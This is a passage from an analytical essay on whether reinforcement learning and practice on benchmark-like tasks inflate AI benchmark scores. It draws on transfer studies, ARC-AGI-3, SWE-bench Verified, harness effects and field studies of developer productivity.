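The researchers attribute the result to repetition in the benchmarks, but the training method could also explain it. In RL the model receives a reward for each attempt but never sees the correct answer, so it has little opportunity to memorise answers even when it trains on the test questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% after supervised training on the same MATH test questions and 42.0% after supervised training on worked solutions to the training questions, so the benchmark could detect memorisation. The advice to developers is the same under either explanation, because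 a test on questions from the training source can't show how far an improvement extends.

To measure that, Chen and colleagues pooled 44,785 problems from the four benchmarks and represented each as an embedding. They trained models on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, then tested them on five sets at increasing distances from it.

| Change after RL, in points | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
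|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit fell with each increase in distance in both models. Each test set had only 80 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's loss of two problems at the farthest distance could easily be chance. The steady decline is better evidence than any single figure. The more distant problems may also have covered a different subject, since the pool mixed mathematics with healthcare.

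The researchers also trained separate models on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. Practice on hard problems helped with easy ones, but practice on easy problems didn't help much with hard ones. A single average would not have shown this difference, because the models' average scores were nearly the same.

They also wrote problems with altered rules, such as a different order of arithmetic operations. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, where it often applied the normal rule anyway. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so we can't tell whether RL caused the weakness or failed to fix it.

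### A high score on harder questions

The clearest failure to transfer comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RL on every combination of three datasets, using 900 examples from each. In the questions, people come and go while objects move or conversations continue, and the model must say what each person knows or believes.

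Training on a dataset greatly improved performance on it. On FANToM, which uses realistic conversations, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, a similar dataset that the researchers didn't use for training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2%. The improvement on FANToM didn't even extend to a new kind of question about the same conversations. The training questions had two possible answers. When the researchers instead asked for a list of the people who knew a fact, the trained models did about as well as the untrained one.

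The third dataset, HiToM, produced a more misleading result. Its questions come in levels, from what Anne believes up to what Anne believes Ben believes Clara believes David thinks. Sarangi and Salam trained a model on the first three levels and tested it on the fourth. After training, the model scored 94.2% on the fourth level, up from 34.2%, but only 73.3% on the simplest questions, up from 65.8%.

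Sarangi and Salam think the model reached 94.2% by using a pattern in the templates from which HiToM's stories were generated, and that the pattern was more useful at higher levels. They didn't identify the pattern, so this is an inference, but it fits the results well. A model that had learned to follow four layers of belief shouldn't do worst with one layer or fail to improve on OpenToM. Without those other results, the 94.2% would look like excellent generalization, because the test questions were both new and more complex than anything in training.

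The same problem appears in robotics. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined CALVIN, a simulated table where a robot arm carries out five instructions in a row. One leading model completed an average of 4.17. When the researchers drew new instruction sequences from the official generator, the scores of the models they tested changed by at most 0.11. But when they moved the blocks to other positions within the range used in training, the leading model's average fell to 3.14. The official test always puts the blocks in the same places, so new sequences from its generator would not have exposed this weakness.

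### Training next to the test

Jiang and colleagues also showed that two models can get nearly the same score for very different reasons. SimplerEnv tests models on a simulated robot arm, but they are usually trained on recordings of real robots. Because the simulation looks so different from the recordings, researchers take a high score as a sign that a model can adapt to new settings. X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter model trained extensively on real and simulated robots, succeeds in 92 of 96 trials.

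SimplerEnv doesn't restrict where the training data comes from. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations by a scripted expert inside the simulator, in conditions very close to those of the official test. For each task, they trained a separate model with 22 million parameters, about a fortieth of X-VLA's size, and no earlier training on robots. Together, these models succeeded in 91 of 96 trials.

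The researchers argue that the score can't show whether a model adapted to the test's conditions or had already practised in them. They don't claim that the small models are as good as X-VLA, or that X-VLA's developers took the same shortcut. They trained the small models by imitation rather than RL, but the problem doesn't depend on the training method. A software lab could do much the same by building environments with a coding benchmark's tools, instructions and style of test suite.

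### Evidence that training carries over

Other experiments found real transfer, including one on a larger model. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used RL to teach Ling-3.0-Flash to write small interactive web applications. The model, from a group at the Chinese company Ant Group, has 124 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. After supervised training, it passed 26.85% of MiniAppBench, the main test of this ability. RL raised the pass rate to 41.25%.

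Gains were smaller than 14.4 points on tests less similar to the training. The score rose by 4.48 points on ArtifactsBench, which also covers interactive web pages but uses different tasks and a different scoring method. On five benchmarks of other abilities, scores rose by 2.20 points for editing code in several languages, 2.20 for reasoning about long documents, 1.83 for factual reliability, 1.65 for following instructions and 0.26 for competition mathematics.

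These benchmarks use different scales, so the numbers don't give an exact rate of transfer. But none of the other scores fell, and the average gain on the five distant tests was about 1.6 points, which is consistent with modest benefits well beyond web pages. The model could also have been regaining ability it lost in the earlier supervised training, because Jin and colleagues compare these scores with the model's scores just before RL, not with the original base model's. Three of the researchers also helped create MiniAppBench. Their ideas about what makes a good web application may have influenced both the training and the main test, which would make the 14.4-point gain more specific to that test than it seems.

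Training can also transfer between subjects that look quite different. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, using supervised training and RL, with no mathematics after pretraining. The share of very hard olympiad-style problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The gain is large, but one success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard and weak evidence that the model became reliable.

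*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, with a program to check each one. Accuracy on 500 ordinary problems from MATH rose from 13% to 55% after supervised training and to 65% after RL. The training included no examples from MATH and no practice with its answer format. RL still improved the score, though most of the gain came from supervised training.

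Some skills seem to carry over to new subjects because they are ways of working rather than knowledge of one subject. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised mathematics problems with a teacher who commented on its mistakes. On programming problems, the model then made better use of feedback later in the conversation, but its first attempts were no better than before, so a lab that tested only first attempts would have missed the benefit.

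Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), RL taught small models to pick the best of several proposed answers. Practice on mathematics also improved their choices between programs, but practice on programs did little for mathematics. The researchers suggest this is because test suites are noisier graders, since a suite can pass a faulty program or reject a good one. Xiaomi's developers reported that RL on coding did help with other kinds of task, so the problem may be particular graders rather than code itself.

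The results were again uneven with a larger model. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method in which a model relearns from selected attempts it made during RL, and reports tests on a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The model trained on mathematics improved on every test of coding and instruction-following. The model trained on code lost 1.77 points on one mathematics competition and gained 1.61 and 2.70 on two others.

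### What separates the cases

Whether two tasks share a subject is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. Training on puzzles helped with olympiad mathematics, but training on questions about a conversation didn't help when questions about the same conversation took a different form. Transfer probably depends on whether the new task rewards the same behaviour. A puzzle and an olympiad problem may both require the model to try a possibility, notice a contradiction and go back. If the model has instead found a pattern in one dataset's wording, that pattern doesn't help when the wording changes.

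Transfer also depends on the model's earlier training. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compared RL on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on logic brought accuracy on the logic test to about 97%, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30% and improved puzzle results little or not at all. The researchers suspect that the model saw too little logic and too few puzzles in pretraining to have an ability that practice in other subjects could bring out. If so, RL should transfer best to work that is well represented on the web and least to specialised tasks that rarely appear there.

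The evidence on puzzles conflicts, however. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which RL on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% and reduced it on coding by 3.23%. The conflicting results could both be correct, because "puzzle" covers many different tasks and the models had different starting points. In the experiment the survey describes, training on mathematics, code and puzzles together avoided the worst losses. This agrees with Nvidia's experience that joint training was safer than training on a single environment.

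Variety seems to help, but a little may not be enough. The model that Sarangi and Salam trained on all three theory-of-mind datasets did no better on OpenToM than the untrained model, and Apple's scores on held-out tests didn't start to rise until the researchers had targeted more than five benchmarks. None of these studies increased the number of RL environments step by step while keeping the total amount of training the same. Such an experiment would show directly how many different environments a lab needs before practice on them starts to help with other work.

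Most of the RL experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than a frontier lab's. The larger models in these studies generally transferred more. In the distance experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 5 points on the middle test set, where the 3-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Ling-3.0-Flash improved on every test outside web applications. In Apple's pretraining experiments, small models did best with only the 3% of text most similar to the targets, while the largest did best with about 30%, so the benefit of close targeting shrank as models grew. Sarangi and Salam's training data, with 900 examples per dataset, was also much narrower than a modern mix of thousands of environments.

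Other differences between these experiments and a frontier lab could make the problem worse. A lab can train for much longer and can generate endless variations on a benchmark's tasks, like Sutskever's student who practises for 10,000 hours. In the theory-of-mind experiments, more training kept raising scores on the practised datasets while scores on the others stayed flat. Model size alone doesn't prevent unfair comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the advantage from practice across models of up to 70 billion parameters.

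The small experiments show that RL can raise a score without improving a closely related skill, and that new questions from the same source may not reveal this. They are less useful for showing how much this happens in a leading lab, and they can't supply the rates assumed in the invented example, 3 points on the benchmark and 0.5 in real work. Tests of the leading models themselves, such as those on ARC-AGI, are better evidence for those rates.

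## What ARC-AGI and SWE-bench show about inflated scores

A developer can prepare a model for ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles and games, or for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by making more tasks of the same kind and training the model on them. Whether this is fair depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. SWE-bench is meant to measure how well a model repairs software, and practice may improve that skill. ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for, so any preparation makes the score harder to interpret. ARC-AGI's creators have put considerable effort into stopping practice from helping.

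### Grid puzzles and a private test

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In a made-up example, the rule might be to recolour the largest shape to match the smallest. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts to draw the result.

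*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every ARC-AGI puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular one. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children acquire very early, such as what counts as an object. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden for scoring. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The Foundation uses the *semi-private* set to test commercial models. Those puzzles have to pass through the companies' own systems, which creates some risk of a leak. The Foundation keeps the fully private set for its competition.

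A hidden set stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still practise on the public puzzles, which the Foundation published partly for that purpose. OpenAI's o3 had the first big success in December 2024. Chollet said in the announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), that OpenAI had trained the system on the public training set. o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within the Foundation's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

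### How generated puzzles can defeat a private test

By 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that its hidden puzzle sets no longer gave enough protection. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a lab could get around them without seeing any hidden puzzles. The lab asks a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the lab trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating the process with the improved model could produce millions of puzzles.

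Suppose every rule combined three of 40 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling a hole. That would make 9,880 possible combinations, and a million generated puzzles would cover each one about 100 times on average. The hidden puzzles would all be new to the model, but it would have practised the rule behind almost every one, so it could recognise rules it was supposed to work out.

The method works only if the hidden puzzles are similar to the public ones. If the designers had drawn the hidden rules from 40 different operations, a million puzzles based on the public set would cover none of them. But designers normally want the two sets to be alike, because a practice set is meant to show people what the test involves.

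Some competitors in the Foundation's 2025 contest generated puzzles openly. The winning team, from Nvidia, scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a model of only four billion parameters. The team combined synthetic puzzles with extra training during the test, so the result doesn't show how much the synthetic puzzles alone helped.

A much smaller system in the same contest shows how little general ability the older puzzles require. The Tiny Recursive Model has seven million parameters and no pretraining, and it can't hold a conversation or write a program. Yet Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. It scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the harder version did limit such a specialised system.

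### Gemini's colour code

The Foundation believes that leading models have benefited from this kind of coverage on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its main published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." People see the puzzles in colour, but models receive them as grids of digits.

Those are the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6. The Foundation's prompt hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI or explained the colours. Randomly matching the ten colours to the ten digits would get both right only once in 90 tries. The model had almost certainly learned the colour code from ARC-AGI material and recognised the format from the digits alone.

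But it could have learned the code in pretraining, since the public puzzles had been available since 2019, along with software for displaying them and many discussions of how to solve them. The line therefore doesn't show that Google generated puzzles, used them in RL or had any hidden ones. It also doesn't show that knowing the colours helped, because a rule about digits works just as well without them.

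Chollet and colleagues write that the overfitting is happening "accidentally or intentionally, although we cannot determine which", and that they can't precisely quantify its effect on scores. Chollet may have been more definite in a February 2026 post, which another commenter quoted in an online discussion that included the user intenex. In the quoted post, he said that scores on the next version would rise fast if big labs targeted it "like they did for ARC-2". The quotation is second-hand and comes with no further evidence about what the labs did.

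### Games unlike the published ones

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later, harder levels.

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are in a semi-private set and half are in a fully private set. The Foundation deliberately made the public games easier, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the hidden games. However many variations on the public games a lab generated, a model trained on them would get no practice at many of the mechanics in the test.

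The designers also tried to make the games different from one another, and checked this by comparing the programs needed to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first encounter with the game.

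These precautions work against variations on known games, but a lab can also invent thousands of new ones. All the games share the same grid, controls and lack of instructions, so a model could practise exploring in that format on the invented games. The Foundation calls this *domain-specific overfitting*. It says its official leaderboard will focus on systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, and will try to discount gains from targeting the benchmark "to the extent possible".

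The Foundation can enforce this rule more easily for the *harness* than for training. The harness is the software that shows the model each screen, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember, and every score depends partly on it. The Foundation chooses the harness for its own tests, but it can't easily check whether a model has practised on similar games, because closed labs don't publish their training mixes.

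An early experiment shows that preparation for specific games can generalize poorly. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and zero without it. On another game, which the harness's designers hadn't seen, it scored zero either way. A test on the first game alone would have suggested that the system had nearly reached human level.

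### What an ARC-AGI-3 score means

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few actions. The score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)<sup>2</sup>

where h is the number of actions in a typical successful first attempt by a human, and a is the number the model used. A cap limits the reward for beating the human figure, and an unfinished level scores zero. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If it needs 100, it would score 1%, although for official tests the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number.

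Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as a person scores 6/15, or 40%. If it uses twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%.

A score of 10% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved a tenth of the games. Squaring also magnifies some improvements. If a model completes the same levels but cuts its actions from three times the human number to one and a half times, its score on those levels rises from 11% to 44%. People don't all score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

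### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The first models to attempt the hidden games could hardly play them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the launch scores as 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Foundation's revised paper, from April, put Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%, but every leading model was still below 1%.

| Model | Score on the semi-private games, standard harness |
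|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The early failures suggest that models relied heavily on games they already knew. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts on the public games and found that both models kept mistaking unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and others. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the mistake into the second level and never recovered.

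Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, linked the low scores to what the labs chose to train their models on. In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he said that developers had trained current models very heavily for coding, and that the models did much worse on things outside their training data. If he was right, labs could expect higher scores from either more varied training or training on similar games.

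Progress sped up in the summer. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, nearly 20 times the score of GPT-5.5, which had come out three months earlier. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran the model only at "high" reasoning effort, so a longer test might have produced a better score.

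In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at its highest setting and 54.8% at "high", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Companies define these settings differently, so the 54.8% isn't strictly comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, but the improvement is large either way. It is also hard to explain by memorisation, because the games are hidden and a model has to discover how each one works while playing.

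### The separate 99.9% result

OpenAI's announcement gave a much higher score, 99.9%, which became better known. That score comes from the Foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that the developer designed for its own model. With this harness, Astra can keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises the record of a game when it grows too long. The Foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down.

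OpenAI had argued for such a test in July, after it noticed that the official harness was making GPT-5.6 Sol lose information. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. With the two features turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

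In his response, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report them clearly. He rejected any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The scores behind the headline also don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better, because OpenAI's 38.3% was on the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% was on the hidden ones.

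TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out a similar problem with comparing Astra's 99.9% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's own launch coverage had done. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result on the standard one.

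The same model produced both of Astra's best scores, so the 37-point difference between them isn't evidence that training inflated either one. The standard score measures how well the model performs with very limited memory. The higher score is probably closer to what customers would get from OpenAI's own software. But Astra's improvement doesn't depend on the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier games with those two features on.

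### Did the labs practise on similar games?

Neither OpenAI nor the Foundation has made clear whether Astra trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says in a footnote that the company's changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this refers to the two harness settings, not to training. The Foundation's report on Astra describes how the model played and doesn't discuss its training data. In OpenAI's announcement, Kamradt praised the model's ability to solve "novel environments". He could vouch that the hidden games were new to the public, but not that OpenAI had never built similar ones.

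The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

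Ning said one would expect this pattern from training on genre-specific data, though the Witness results can't reveal what data Anthropic used. Kamradt replied that the unusual game might be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing it badly overall. The familiar puzzle is also weak evidence about novelty, since a strong model should recognise common mechanics. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

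Gains on two benchmarks can differ because their scoring rules differ, and the squared formula can exaggerate a jump on ARC-AGI-3. Witness is still the most useful check on the Opus 5 result, because it tests a closely related skill on private games and the improvement on it was smaller. Similarly, in the web-application experiment with Ling-3.0-Flash, training helped most on the test most similar to the training tasks and less on others.

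The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have targeted the benchmark because Opus 5, unlike earlier models, came out after the format was public. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Foundation had released three preview games in July 2025, long before GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out, and both models still scored below 0.5%. However, a lab may have paid little attention to the format until the full benchmark appeared in March.

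OpenAI's own results for Astra suggest that it improved more broadly than practice on puzzle games would explain. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3%, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation, up from 18.1%. Like ARC-AGI-3, both require a model to take many steps and respond to what happens. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 seems to reflect a real improvement at long interactive tasks, but not an equally large improvement at everything.

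The Foundation doesn't consider Astra to be artificial general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A model could excel at discovering the rules of a small, closed game and still struggle with a vague request from a customer.

### Why SWE-bench is easier to copy

ARC-AGI-3's designers could make its hidden games unlike the public ones because they were free to invent new mechanics. But the bugs in a software-repair benchmark have to resemble ordinary bugs, or the benchmark would no longer measure the skill that customers want.

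The format is also easy to reproduce. Pipelines such as SWE-rebench's automatically turn GitHub bugs into tasks of the same form, so a lab can train a model on the benchmark's whole procedure without using any of its tasks.

A score can therefore be misleading in several ways, which need different remedies. If the model saw the benchmark's items in training, the benchmark needs new ones. If a test requires something the bug report doesn't mention, someone has to correct the test. If the model has practised on thousands of similar bugs, new items and better tests from the same kinds of repository won't show whether it can do other software work.

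### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI found the first two problems in an audit it published in February 2026. It examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. Of those 138, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

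The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because it describes the ones that models found hardest, and broken tests are one reason a problem looks hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If a correct repair could never pass the tests for those problems, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%.

A correct repair sometimes meets a faulty test's unstated demands by chance. A model that has seen the original fix can meet them more reliably, because it knows which function name or error message the programmers chose. Faulty tests therefore lower the scores of models that solve problems honestly more than those of models that have seen the answers. Near the top of the scale, a few extra points may reflect memory more than skill.

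A test that rejects good work makes a score too low, so the broken tests by themselves are not evidence of inflation. The audit also provides little evidence about benchmark-adjacent practice, which doesn't involve the benchmark's own items.

By September, OpenAI's table of coding results for Astra no longer included SWE-bench Verified and instead listed Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Replacing the benchmark removes items that models have seen, but developers can practise for its successors too. Xiaomi, for example, tracked its model's DeepSWE score throughout RL.

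Results on those successors already conflict. On DeepSWE, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and Astra 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. Training on tasks similar to DeepSWE's could produce this pattern, as could a real difference between repairing code and working at a command line, or faulty tasks that limit DeepSWE scores to about 74%. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, but a buyer who saw only the DeepSWE results would greatly overestimate how similar the two models are.

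Passing tests is also a narrower aim than writing code that a project's maintainers would accept. For FrontierCode, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions, and aim for "clean, mergeable code". A test suite like the one for the date bug doesn't check any of those things. OpenAI says the instructions it gave Astra resemble those in Codex, its coding product, and that it didn't optimise them for the benchmark.

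### Old tasks and fresh ones

A more direct way to look for inflation is to compare a model's results on old tasks with its results on tasks that appeared after its training. OpenAI did this for a related kind of programming, turning known security flaws into working attacks. It was concerned that Astra's exposure to historical flaws might have affected its score on ExploitBench, so it built a second version of the benchmark using flaws from June to August 2026.

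| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the new flaws, as one would expect if they had learned about the old ones from published reports and attack code. But recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, because software makers keep adding defences, and the two tests may not count success in exactly the same way. A fair estimate would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty, so Astra's 61-point drop is at best an upper limit on the inflation.

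Astra beat its predecessor by 21.5 points on the old flaws and by 33.5 points on the new ones. The old benchmark probably made both models look better than they were, but it understated how much Astra had improved, because a score can't rise above 100%. During the test on recent flaws, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it couldn't have learned from a published report.

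### Separating inflation from real gains

The clearest demonstration of inflation is the Duke harness, which raised one model's score from zero to 97.1% on a game its designers had prepared for but gave no improvement on a game they hadn't. That experiment tested software, however, not a lab's training mix. The audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that leading models had seen test items during training, which makes some of their successes suspect, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained. Gemini's colour code shows exposure to ARC-AGI material, but not whether that exposure raised its score. Opus 5's smaller gain on Witness fits benchmark-adjacent training better than either of these findings does, but it comes from one private benchmark and has other possible explanations.

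Broken tests in SWE-bench Verified and lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness are measurement faults that can make a capable model look worse than it is.

Astra's results on hidden games and recent security flaws are good evidence of real improvement, even if OpenAI trained it on similar tasks, because the answers weren't available for it to learn. The results don't show how much of that improvement carries over to customers' own work.

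## Whether environment choice explains the gap between scores and real work

Sutskever suggested that models do worse in ordinary work than on evals partly because labs take their training tasks from the evals. At least four other factors could explain such a gap, even at a lab that ignored benchmarks when choosing its environments.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training followed the benchmarks | Of two models with equal scores, the one that practised more on benchmark-like tasks does worse in use, and a different training mix narrows the gap |
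| Models generalize weakly whatever the mix | A different mix changes which tasks a model is good at, but it remains poor at anything unfamiliar |
| Benchmarks leave out messy or long work | Models do as well as their scores suggest on clear, checkable jobs, and worse on vague or long ones |
| Human review is a bottleneck | The amount of code rises a great deal and the number of finished products much less, and more reviewers would help even with the same model |
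| Adoption is slow | Gains are large where people use models heavily, and grow as people gain experience |

These explanations make overlapping predictions. Sutskever's account depends on both weak generalization and benchmark-led training, so the second explanation competes with it only if no realistic choice of environments would help much. The third is also hard to separate from the first, because work that is difficult to grade tends to be missing from both benchmarks and training, whether or not anybody copied a benchmark.

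### Field studies of programmers

The best-known trial comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

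METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (38% less to 9% more for the first group, and 15% less to 9% more for the second). METR considers the results unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

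The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

These trials measure whether AI helps, not whether scores are inflated. A model whose score isn't inflated could still slow down someone who knows a project very well, because explaining the task and checking the result take time.

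*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers at one software company wrote from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

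Some of that increase would have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave smaller and less certain estimates.

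Engineers could game a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the count doesn't show how useful the extra code was. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

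The results fit slow adoption fairly well. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing and doubled after about nine months. However, the models also improved during those months.

They also fit the bottleneck explanation. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The company didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, but the reversal rate would miss code that works but is hard to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, also found that reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line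 of code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

One result could support Sutskever. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was only 12% and could not be distinguished from zero. The company's old core is in Ruby, while much of the newer code is in Python, the language of SWE-bench Verified. Training modeled on that benchmark would help more with Python. But old code also depends more on undocumented knowledge, and the web contains a lot of Python for pretraining, so these factors could also explain the difference.

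### How a bottleneck shrinks the gains

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. Among developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (recorded code changes) rose by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

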